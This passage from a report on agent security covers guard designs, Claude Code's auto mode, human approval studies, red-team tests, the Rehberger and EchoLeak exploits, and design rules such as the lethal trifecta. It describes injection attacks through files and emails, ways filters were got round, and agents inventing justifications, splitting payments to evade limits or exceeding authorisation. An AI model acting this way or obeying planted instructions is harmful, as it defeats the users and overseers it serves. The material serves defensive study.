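The failures of the other guards show why a next step can help. In 20 runs of the business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the booking 13 times, and in five of those the agent never booked a flight. A guard that used a language model as judge did explain its decisions, but it misread the manual and blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple look-ups.

MENTOR's tests measured compliance with manuals and included no injections. Under attack, the source of the suggested values would matter. A correction that takes the supplier's account from the email would make the security software recommend the attacker's account, whereas taking it from the saved payees is safe.

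### Choosing between refusing and revising

An agent under attack often has a legitimate task mixed with a planted one, so abandoning everything loses useful work. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) addresses this with TRIAD, in which a separate guard model reads each plan before the agent acts. The guard lets the plan proceed, tells the agent to refuse, or sends back written criticism so that the agent can drop the harmful part and keep the rest. The agent gets at most three revisions.

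Across four acting models and two kinds of injection, average attack success fell from 74.45% to 10.42%, and completion of the user's task rose from 28.45% to 68.60%. For indirect injection alone, attack success fell from 69.0% to 7.8%, and task completion rose from 41.5% to 72.7%.

The option to revise wasn't enough by itself. With the same three options but an untrained guard, attack success under indirect injection was even lower, at 5.4%, but agents completed only 26.5% of tasks because the guard usually chose to refuse. Training the guard on examples of contaminated plans raised task completion by 46 percentage points and attack success by 2.4 points. However, the guard is a model-based check and the attacks came from two fixed templates, so an adaptive attacker might succeed much more often.

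| System | What the agent receives | Task completion | Compared with | Injections in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | The broken rule and a hint | 68.9% → 70.9% | Bare denial | No |
| MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini on airline tasks | The broken rule and a permitted call | 34% → 61% | No guard | No |
| TRIAD, indirect injection | Criticism of the plan | 41.5% → 72.7% | No guard | Yes |

The much larger gains for MENTOR and TRIAD don't show that their messages are better, because LeanGuard's figure measures only the effect of the explanation, while theirs include everything the guard does. Injections were also diverting TRIAD's agents from their tasks before the guard was added, so blocking the attacks could improve their results more.

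*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) tested corrective feedback on a wider range of errors, most of them unrelated to injection. With Claude Opus 4.5, guards that allowed two retries turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and two of 429 successes into failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both ran the guards and scored the results, so the scoring could miss the same errors as the guards.

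### How much a denial should reveal

An explanation that helps an honest agent can also show other agents how to get round the rule. In the business-class task, the booking tool's rejection included the requirement for an urgent business need, and unguarded agents often invented one. MENTOR's message offered economy class as an alternative without drawing attention to the exception.

Revealing a numerical limit carries a similar risk. If a denial says that payments above $500 need approval, a model trying to pay $900 could split the payment in two. It is safer to tell the model only that this payment needs the user's approval and to record the full reason in a log the model can't read. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) describes a negotiation system that works this way, giving a seller agent feedback on a rejected offer without revealing the buyer's price limit.

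An attacker who plants an email usually can't see the denial, but the assistant might quote it in a reply, telling the attacker which rule to avoid. This information is more useful against a pattern filter, or a rule that covers only one of several tools, than against a rule with no gaps. For example, if payments can go only to saved payees, knowing the rule doesn't help the attacker get money sent to a new account.

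Developers can at least keep denial messages from suggesting alternatives that no policy has checked. Lian and colleagues examined 403 distinct denial messages in public policy files for Gemini CLI, a coding agent, and found that at least 62 suggested another way to continue. Most of these suggestions were harmless, but some accompanied security rules.

### Retries and lost privileges

Agents can run into the same barrier many times. *Permission Denied* (August 2026) reports that coding runs that hit a network block averaged 10.5 denials, compared with 1.4 for runs that hit a limit on user privileges. Each time an agent alters a call, it gets another chance to find a gap in a fixed rule. If the check is model-based, even an identical call might pass on a later attempt.

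Existing limits on retries are low. The negotiation system allows one revision and takes no action that round after a second rejection, while *OSGuard* (2026) ends the whole task after a fixed number of retries. Claude Code takes a gentler approach, returning to manual approval by a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In TRIAD's tests, 93.4% of requests for revision needed only one further round, and 2.5% reached the limit, so a low cap should do little harm there.

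If the bank's reply to a payment request gets lost, the payment may already have gone through, and a retry could pay twice. To avoid this, LeanGuard records a call before running it and doesn't repeat one whose outcome is unknown.

A designer could also remove privileges from the session after a suspicious denial, but agents that are not under attack trigger denials too. Sankar and colleagues examined unguarded runs from DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and found that LeanGuard would have stopped at least one call in 72.6% of runs under attack and 76.2% of harmless ones. The policy allowed reading but almost no writing, which made harmless denials unusually common. Under such a policy, a denial provides almost no evidence about whether an attack is under way.

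The reason for a denial can help show whether an attack caused it. An attempt to pay an account that appears only in an incoming email is stronger evidence of an attack than a call with a missing argument. Even then, if the software removed every privilege, an attacker could disable the assistant with a single email. The software could instead suspend payments and changes to saved payees until the user has reviewed the email, while letting the assistant continue to read and summarise.

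### When the check itself fails

A check can crash, time out or lack the data it needs. A check that fails open then lets the action go ahead, while one that fails closed stops it. LeanGuard fails closed, and it treats an error differently from an ordinary "false". If it treated them the same, a rule that allows payment when an account is not on a fraud list could approve every account if the list failed to load.

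Failing closed caused relatively few of the task failures under LeanGuard. In the DTap tests, agents with LeanGuard failed 1,918 harmless tasks that they had completed without it. A fail-closed error was the first intervention in only 103 of them, or about 5%. In nearly all the others, LeanGuard had denied a step that the task needed.

Attackers can cause such failures deliberately. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) shows that hostile content can keep a reasoning-based check running far longer than normal. It also shows that a time or length limit still leaves the designer to choose between letting unchecked actions through and blocking legitimate work. For a payment, blocking is the better choice, because the user can still pay by hand. A public exchange rate lookup could reasonably go ahead unchecked if the request carries no private data.

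## Deployed systems: company measurements and reported failures

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines most of the layers described so far. In manual mode, the user must approve most commands before they run. In auto mode, a model-based check makes most of those decisions. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026 and later on all plans, so these layers now cover users who never chose them.

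### The layers of auto mode

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, and one of the project's files contains a planted instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address. Claude Code can read the file without approval. Before the acting model receives the contents, a classifier that Anthropic calls a probe scans them for signs of an injection. If it finds any, the software adds a warning but still passes the contents on. The acting model's training should then lead it to ignore the instruction.

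If the model instead proposes a command that would send the passwords, the software checks it in a fixed order, starting with the user's own rules, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. A deny rule blocks the command, an ask rule stops it until the user approves, and an allow rule lets it run. If no rule applies, the software automatically permits read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder, with a few exceptions. Everything else goes to a second model, the action classifier.

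When the classifier blocks an action, the acting model usually receives the name of the rule it broke and can look for a safer way to do the work. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version, in which the software ended an unattended run when it reached the limit because there was nobody to ask. The current version blocks the action but lets the agent continue, so an agent that has accepted an attacker's instruction can keep trying variations.

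| Layer | What decides | Can an attacker's wording change the decision? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny rule on a whole tool | A fixed list | No | Structural control |
| Deny rule on a command | A pattern matched against the command's text | Yes, if the model writes the command differently | Pattern filter |
| Probe on tool results | A classifier | Yes | Model-based check |
| Refusal | The acting model | Yes | Behavioural refusal |
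| Action classifier | A second model | Yes, but only indirectly | Model-based check |
| Hard denial | The same second model | Yes, but only indirectly | Model-based check |
| Return to manual approval | A counter, then a person | The counter, no; the person, yes | Mixed |
| Sandbox, if the user turns it on | Limits set by the operating system | No | Structural control |

Hard denials cover data theft by default, and neither the user's consent nor any exception can lift them. But Anthropic's configuration guide explains that each one is written in ordinary prose that the classifier reads, so the classifier still has to recognise that an action falls under it. For actions that must never run, the guide recommends a deny rule in settings that the organisation controls, because the software applies it before the classifier is involved.

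Restrictions that the user states in conversation are weaker still. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block, but it relies on rereading the message at every check. The restriction is lost if the software drops that message, which may happen when it shortens a long conversation to save space.

The classifier usually fails closed, so the software denies an action if there is no usable verdict.

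### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the commands that the acting model proposes, but not the results of tool calls or the acting model's own explanations. In the password example, it receives a request to fix a bug and a command that sends passwords to a stranger, but not the file with the planted instruction. It can block the command because the user never asked for it.

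The classifier is a model, but the system is structured so that it doesn't see tool results. An attacker's text therefore can't reach it directly, though it can still be influenced indirectly. The acting model writes the commands, so an attacker who controls that model can influence what the classifier reads. A hostile project could also include its own instruction file, since that file normally sits in the project folder. Anthropic closed a similar gap by making the classifier ignore configuration settings stored with a project, because a project could otherwise add exceptions for itself.

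Withholding tool results also removes useful evidence. If the agent tries to delete a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation. It reports that adding tool results and the model's explanations made the classifier worse on Anthropic's tests of overeager behaviour, in which the agent goes further than the user authorised. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

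The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. The second rechecks only the actions the first flagged, using written reasoning. Anthropic published error rates for an early version based on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic) |
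|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first would have blocked, so it reduces false alarms and increases misses. The 17% is 9 of 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

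### People as a layer of defence

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To test how people respond to a harmful one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

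Of 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command, while the classifier blocked it in 937 of the same 1,053 cases (89%). The share of dangerous commands that testers rejected fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier in this study, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Both points make the comparison less exact, but neither is likely to account for the whole gap of 75 percentage points.

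Anthropic also reports where the two disagreed, which makes it possible to work out how well they would have performed together:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone would have let 116 commands run. If the tester could also have stopped commands, 110 would have run, compared with about 100 if the classifier's and testers' errors had been independent. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were less useful against the commands that the classifier missed.

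This applies to people who answer a constant stream of requests. Someone who saw only a few serious cases might do better. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, which suggests that they read some requests closely, though many of those rejections may reflect preference rather than danger. Auto mode comes closer to showing users only a few serious cases when it returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, but Anthropic hasn't published how often users catch a harmful action at that point.

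Data from real use are consistent with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and the sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

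### Users who loosen the controls

Users can also remove a layer altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own allow-rule for shell commands, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed a programming language such as Python to run any script, which permits nearly as much. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

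An allow-rule is as fixed and immune to persuasion as any other structural control, but it gives no protection if it permits everything. The people who wrote these rules were probably tired of interruptions. With such a rule in place, a stack that nominally requires a person to approve every command may in practice rely only on the acting model's refusal. It would be a mistake to count human review when estimating that stack's joint miss rate.

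Auto mode partly addresses this problem by suspending the broadest allow-rules while it is on, but narrower rules stay in force. For instance, a rule that permits a particular test command could let that command run with a harmful option without being sent to the classifier, although a stricter setting sends every shell command for review. Within the classifier, a developer's personal exception can override company restrictions other than hard denials, so only a deny rule gives the company the final decision.

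### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not been given, with ten attempts at each. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Without extra safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 19.03% with full access to the computer and 5.83% in Codex's Auto-review mode.

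The table converts these percentages to counts, assuming the 0.09% covers the same three Claude models. The last column gives the highest true rate reasonably compatible with each count (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval) if all attempts were independent.

| System | Successful attempts | Rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each Claude model, auto mode | 0 of 720 | 0% | 0.4% |
| Three Claude models, no added safeguards | 2 of 2,160 | 0.09% | 0.3% |
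| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% | 22% |

But repeated attempts at one scenario are not independent. If every attempt at a scenario had the same outcome, the Claude result would amount to no successes in 72 cases, and the upper bound would be 4.1%. The true uncertainty lies between that figure and the one that assumes independence. Because each scenario was attempted repeatedly, the 42 successes in Auto-review could also have come from as few as five scenarios.

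The test also provides very little evidence about auto mode. Without it, only two of 2,160 attempts against the three Claude models succeeded, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Even if it had no effect, another 2,160 attempts would have about a 14% chance of producing no successes. The Codex figures are better evidence for adding a check, since Auto-review stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

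Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results, so a low success rate could mean that the attacks were out of date. An attacker who spent the same effort on Opus 5 might do better. The comparison between companies has two other weaknesses. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which left out the protections in each company's own browser products, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

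### Attacks that auto mode had to stop

The July 2026 system card for Opus 5 has better evidence about the added layers. Anthropic also ran the browser and coding tests described earlier with safeguards on, and some of the models tested were much easier to attack than Opus 5. The probe was the only added layer in the coding test. All figures below are for models that reasoned before answering.

| Test and added layers | Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success |
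|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, auto mode | Opus 5 | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 of 129 |
| Browser, auto mode | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% → 0.08% | 81 → 1 of 129 |
| Browser, auto mode | Mythos 5 | 29.7% → 0% | 71 → 0 of 129 |
| Coding, probe only | Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Coding, probe only | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
| Coding, probe only | Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 8 → 11 of 40 |

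Mythos 5 by itself followed almost a third of the browser injections, but none succeeded in auto mode. The added layers stopped about 380 attacks that the model had not refused, which is far more informative than a drop from two successes to zero. The probe alone was less effective, cutting successful attempts by about 70% on Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 but barely changing the rate on Mythos 5.

Anthropic writes in the same card that the probe and the classifier "fail independently" because the probe examines incoming data and the classifier examines outgoing actions. Acting at different points doesn't make two layers independent. Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier misses attacks that the probe has missed, and the browser test always ran the two layers together. In Claude Code, an attack can also succeed after the probe detects it, because the probe only adds a warning and the acting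 model can still follow the injected instructions after reading it.

A test with synthetic attacks shows that the classifier also misses some attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether the code was public. Apollo then tried a separate set that Anthropic had never received. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

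In other tests, the benefit of added layers varied widely. In an earlier test of Claude's browser extension, Anthropic measured an adaptive attacker's success rate at 8.0% against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards, and 1.4% with improved safeguards. VentureBeat reports that safeguards on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface lowered an attacker's chance of at least one success in 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

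### Two attacks that got through

In response to the August figures, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, but he wanted more independent confirmation that it stopped injections. One of his concerns was that an agent might follow a project's instructions to install a software package that looked routine but was hostile. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would prevent this.

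Within two weeks of auto mode becoming the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a somewhat similar attack. He asked Claude Code, running Opus 5, to summarise a web page he controlled. The agent took a series of steps that each looked reasonable and ended up running his code on the user's computer. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he tried three variants five times each and succeeded in 60% to 80% of attempts, depending on the variant.

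Those rates come from three or four successes in five attempts. Four out of five is compatible with a true rate from 28% to more than 99%. Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. They are still enough to rule out a success rate near zero.

Both kinds of defence contributed to the failure. The acting model correctly refused to run a program supplied by the site. Rehberger had expected this refusal, and the model's own substitute ran his code without the model detecting it. The classifier had allowed the steps leading up to this. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few runs the model then detected a problem and tried to stop the harmful process, but the classifier denied the command.

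Rehberger's account doesn't establish why the classifier did this. One possible reason is that the classifier never receives tool results. This keeps an attacker's text away from it, but here it also withheld the evidence of an attack that the acting model had seen. The classifier had only a request to summarise a page and a command to shut down a running process that the user had never mentioned.

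Three days after his first post, Willison added a correction, prompted by a reader, that this was not a classic prompt injection because the model followed no planted instructions. The attacker had arranged the model's surroundings to make its own work dangerous, and Willison suggested calling this a confused environment attack. Rehberger's success rate doesn't contradict the zero in 720, because the two tests measured different things. Better training against planted instructions might not have prevented this attack.

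Anthropic told Rehberger that the product was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company described auto mode as a convenience backed by a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee." Anthropic hadn't responded publicly when The Next Web published its report. The company's documentation also warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended at launch that people use it in isolated environments. But most users now get auto mode by default, and that default doesn't include isolation. Rehberger and Willison both recommend running unattended agents in a sandbox with limited network access and no passwords or keys within reach.

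AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a second case, which did involve planted instructions. They were spread through the source code of a software library, and when a user asked an agent to check that library for security problems, the attacker could run code on the user's machine. With standard settings, the attack worked against Claude Code in auto mode with three models and against Codex in Auto-review mode with GPT-5.5. One of the three Claude Code models was Sonnet 5, which had withstood all 720 attempts in the Trajectory Labs test.

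Company measurements and case reports complement each other. Anthropic can count approvals across all its users and run thousands of attacks, which outsiders can't do, so its figures are the best available evidence of how often a layer works under stated conditions. But the company also chooses which tests to commission and publish, and a rate measured on 72 scenarios doesn't extend to attacks that weren't included. A single working exploit disproves a claim that a stack stops everything, but case reports can't establish how often such failures occur in ordinary use, because researchers seldom report attacks that fail. Neither source shows how many real attackers have tried.

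### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI took a more structural approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people with unusually high security needs, such as executives. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presents it as a fixed limit on top of the company's existing protections, which include model training and monitoring. OpenAI first offered it to organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

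The setting is meant to stop data from leaving even if the model follows an injected instruction. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so it sends no live request that could carry private text to an attacker's server. It can't download files or fetch images from the web. Deep research and agent mode are unavailable with the setting on, and OpenAI says it disables features when it can't give strong guarantees about the data.

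Lockdown Mode avoids some of auto mode's problems because no wording can make an agent use a tool it doesn't have. But it also removes much of what makes an agent useful. The invoice assistant couldn't pay anyone in Lockdown Mode, so the setting doesn't help a user who needs it to make payments safely. OpenAI has published no figures on how many attacks Lockdown Mode stops or how many users leave it on. Users of personal accounts can turn it off for a single conversation if they find it inconvenient, much as Claude Code's users loosened their permission rules.

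Several gaps remain even when Lockdown Mode is on. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that an injection in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still make an answer wrong. In workplaces, administrators decide which connected apps stay available, and data could leak through any of them. OpenAI advises administrators not to let an app write anything unless they are sure an attacker couldn't see the result. Reading from a trusted app is less risky but can still give an attacker something to steal. The setting also does not affect network access in Codex, so an organisation that turned it on for ChatGPT would need separate controls for its programmers.

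Browser agents make this kind of limit harder to apply, because they need live websites and often run where the user is already logged in. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes attacks on several such products that spread false information or leaked data from one site to another. The company attributes these attacks to inadequate isolation between the agent and the user's accounts. Ordinary browsers have long had barriers that stop one website from reading another's data, but an agent with access to both sites can transfer data between them.

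### EchoLeak

A fixed limit on where data can go may also have a gap, as it did in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a person's work emails and documents. In June 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, disclosed an attack it called EchoLeak. An outsider sent an ordinary-looking email, and when the recipient later asked Copilot a related question, the assistant could retrieve the email and send private information to the attacker without the recipient clicking on anything.

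Several layers of defence failed, each for a different reason. A classifier meant to detect injections missed the email because its instructions read as if they were addressed to the human recipient. The acting model then followed the instructions. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers but missed links written in a less common format. The user's browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would forward requests to an outside server.

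The classifier and the acting model both failed because of how the email was worded. The address list was structural, so no wording could have added the attacker's server to it, but it failed because its designers had approved a service that could itself contact any address. All the layers could fail together without sharing a weakness, because the researchers could look for a gap in each one separately and then combine the gaps in a single email. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim Labs published it, and said no customers had been affected.

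## When a structural control is needed

Whether an action needs a structural control depends on how much harm attackers could do without it. Structural controls cost money and make an agent less useful, and they don't remove all risk: EchoLeak got past fixed limits as well as models. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact, which a designer can use to make a rough calculation.

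### Expected loss for a draft and a payment

Expected loss = n · p · h

Here n is the number of exposures (times an agent reads an attack), p is the chance that each attack succeeds, and h is the harm from each success.

Suppose a company's staff all use the invoice assistant, and their inboxes receive 10,000 hostile emails a year. In one case, the emails are written to make the assistant alter a draft reply that a person will read before sending. Undoing a bad edit takes a minute or two of someone's time, worth $2. In the other, they are written to make the assistant trigger a $10,000 payment that the bank can't recall.

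| Action | Harm per success | Attack success rate | Expected successes a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft edit | $2 | 1% | 100 | $200 |
| Draft edit | $2 | 0.01% | 1 | $2 |
| Payment | $10,000 | 1% | 100 | $1,000,000 |
| Payment | $10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | $10,000 |

Even the higher rate is tolerable for the draft, because almost any extra control would cost more than the $200 it could save. For the payment, the company still loses an average of $10,000 a year if the model resists 9,999 attacks in 10,000. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one loss in a year is 63%.

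The alternative is to let the assistant pay only accounts the company has already saved. Suppose 100 suppliers change banks each year and confirming each change costs $50. The rule then costs $5,000 a year, half the expected loss from relying on the model alone. Using the model alone would be cheaper only if fewer than one attack in 20,000 succeeded.

A developer would struggle to show that a model is that reliable. If none of N independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/N, so the developer would need around 60,000 failed attacks in a row. Even the Trajectory Labs result for auto mode, no successes in 720 attempts, leaves room for a rate of 0.4%, which would cost this company $400,000 a year. (Those attacks targeted coding agents, so the result may not apply to invoices anyway.)

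The number of exposures can also grow. At a success rate of 0.01%, each hostile email earns the attacker an average of $1, far more than it costs to send, so attackers would have good reason to send more. Limiting the size of a payment makes each email less profitable as well as less harmful. It also protects a company that couldn't survive one very large loss, a risk that average losses don't reflect.

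Small harms can also add up. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service again and again. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline. The paper's system therefore enforces limits on totals, such as three emails per task, as well as on single actions, such as $200 per transfer.

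### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Designers often have no figures for n or p, so several groups have proposed simpler rules about which capabilities an agent may combine. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make such an agent send them private data. Willison thinks the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three.

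The invoice assistant has all three. Its inbox holds private mail and accepts messages from anyone, and its sending tool can send data out. Willison considers this last ability the easiest of the three to remove in most systems. Without the sending tool, the assistant could still draft replies to suppliers, but a person would have to send them.

This rule covers only data theft. An assistant that can't send email could still pay the wrong account. Data may even leak through the payment tool, if the bank lets the payer attach a message and the assistant puts private text in it.

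Users can also create the dangerous combination without realising it. Willison notes that companies usually fix reported leaks in their own products by blocking the route by which data leaves, but can't do this for tools that users combine themselves. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to language models, makes such combinations easy. In one case, a single GitHub tool had all three capabilities, since it could read public comments from strangers, read private code and publish proposed changes.

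### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the warning to harmful actions. It allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes something or communicates with the outside

An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, with human approval or some other reliable check. The invoice assistant has all three because it reads strangers' emails, has access to a bank account and makes payments.

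The company could remove A by letting the assistant read email only from trusted senders. The assistant would then miss invoices from new suppliers, and an attacker who took over a trusted supplier's mailbox could still reach it. Removing B would cut off the assistant's access to the bank, so it couldn't do its job. The most practical choice is to restrict C, either by allowing payments only to saved accounts or by asking a person to approve each payment.

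Both versions satisfy the rule, but they don't protect equally well. The list of saved accounts blocks every payment to a new account. An approval prompt depends on the person answering it, and Meta itself recommends further layers because users may confirm a request blindly.

The limit applies to a session because a new session starts with an empty context. But Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) points out that an injection saved to an agent's long-term memory affects every later session that reads it. A designer who relies on fresh sessions should therefore treat stored memory as untrusted input too.

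Meta also allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session. For example, it could search the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Meta acknowledges that some useful agents don't fit the rule, such as those that run in the background with nobody available to approve their actions. The rule also doesn't cover what Meta considers less serious results of an injection, such as false information in an answer. For the invoice assistant, a false phone number could still lead to a large loss.

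### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six ways to approach this, including the dual-model pattern and code-then-execute, its name for the method CaMeL uses.

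| Pattern | What it forbids | Effect on the invoice assistant | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model never receives the results of its actions | It can start a prewritten payment routine but can't read the email | Developers must write every action in advance |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool results can't add or change steps | An email can't add a forwarding step but can supply a false account | The agent can't change its plan when it finds something unexpected |
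| Map-reduce | One document can't affect how the agent reads another | A separate model marks each email "invoice" or "not an invoice", so a hostile email can only mislabel itself | The agent can't easily do tasks that need free-form comparison |
| Dual-model | The model that plans never reads untrusted text | The email can't choose a tool but can supply a false account | The planner works without knowing what the email says |
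| Code-then-execute | Untrusted text can't change the program | As above, unless a policy also checks where the account came from | The task has to fit a program written in advance |
| Context minimisation | The user's original message can't affect later steps | A hostile email pasted into the request can't alter the final answer directly, but may distort the first step | The answer can't use details that the software has removed |

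How much usefulness an assistant loses under a pattern depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose very little under a fixed plan, because its steps should rarely depend on what outsiders write. The FIDES analysis of AgentDojo supports this for office work, but far more of the banking tasks depended on outside data, so an assistant that pays bills could lose much more.

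The safest design in the paper greatly restricts coding agents. A separate model converts outside documentation into a strict list of functions, with each name limited to, say, 30 characters, so the agent never reads the explanations or examples that programmers rely on.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining design patterns and building agents for specific jobs. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They argue from ten case studies rather than measurements, so they explain what each design prevents but don't show how many tasks an agent would still complete.

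### Official advice on the risk that remains

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises organisations to plan for an attacker who has direct access to the agent's tools. If they can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job. For the invoice assistant, this means planning as if a stranger could use the company's payment tool. The company clearly wouldn't accept that if the tool had no restrictions, but it might be able to tolerate the worst result if the tool paid only known suppliers, up to a small monthly limit.

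The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, takes a similar view. In August, OWASP (2026) released a new top ten list of risks for language-model applications, with prompt injection again first. OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model may do and where its outputs may go. Invicti quotes OWASP's advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." In September, OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help developers enforce such limits while an agent is running.

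OWASP bases three quarters of its ranking on a vote by practitioners and one quarter on 7,714 recorded incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer reach public databases. Attacks could also be rarer than practitioners fear, or victims may often miss them. The incident count is consistent with all three explanations, so the invoice company can't use it to estimate how many attacks to expect.

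OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the employer's software limits how much the worker can refund. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a person in the same job would have, then giving them to the agent. If a clerk who pays invoices needs a colleague's approval to add a new payee, an agent doing that job should need it too. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person, but says using one may not always be feasible or affordable.

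### The dispute over what counts as protection

Willison argues that a defence that only lowers the odds of a successful attack is not a security boundary. In his 2025 post, he says that stopping 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security, and he has since said the same of 99%. An article in The Economist favoured a different approach, comparing language models to the unreliable iron that Victorian engineers made safe by overbuilding. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison objects that an attacker will look for the 1% of attacks that work, a problem bridge builders don't have. The expected-loss calculation supports Willison's argument for the payment but not for the draft, where a 1% failure rate costs $200 a year.

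Fixed rules have also failed, as several cases that Willison collected show:

- Claude's web tool could open only addresses that came from the user, a search or a page it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site on which the agent spelled out private details through its choice of links.
- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, could contact only approved domains. One was Anthropic's own service, so an attacker could have the agent upload files there to the attacker's account.
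- Salesforce's software loaded images only from trusted domains, but one of these had expired, and security researchers registered it themselves.

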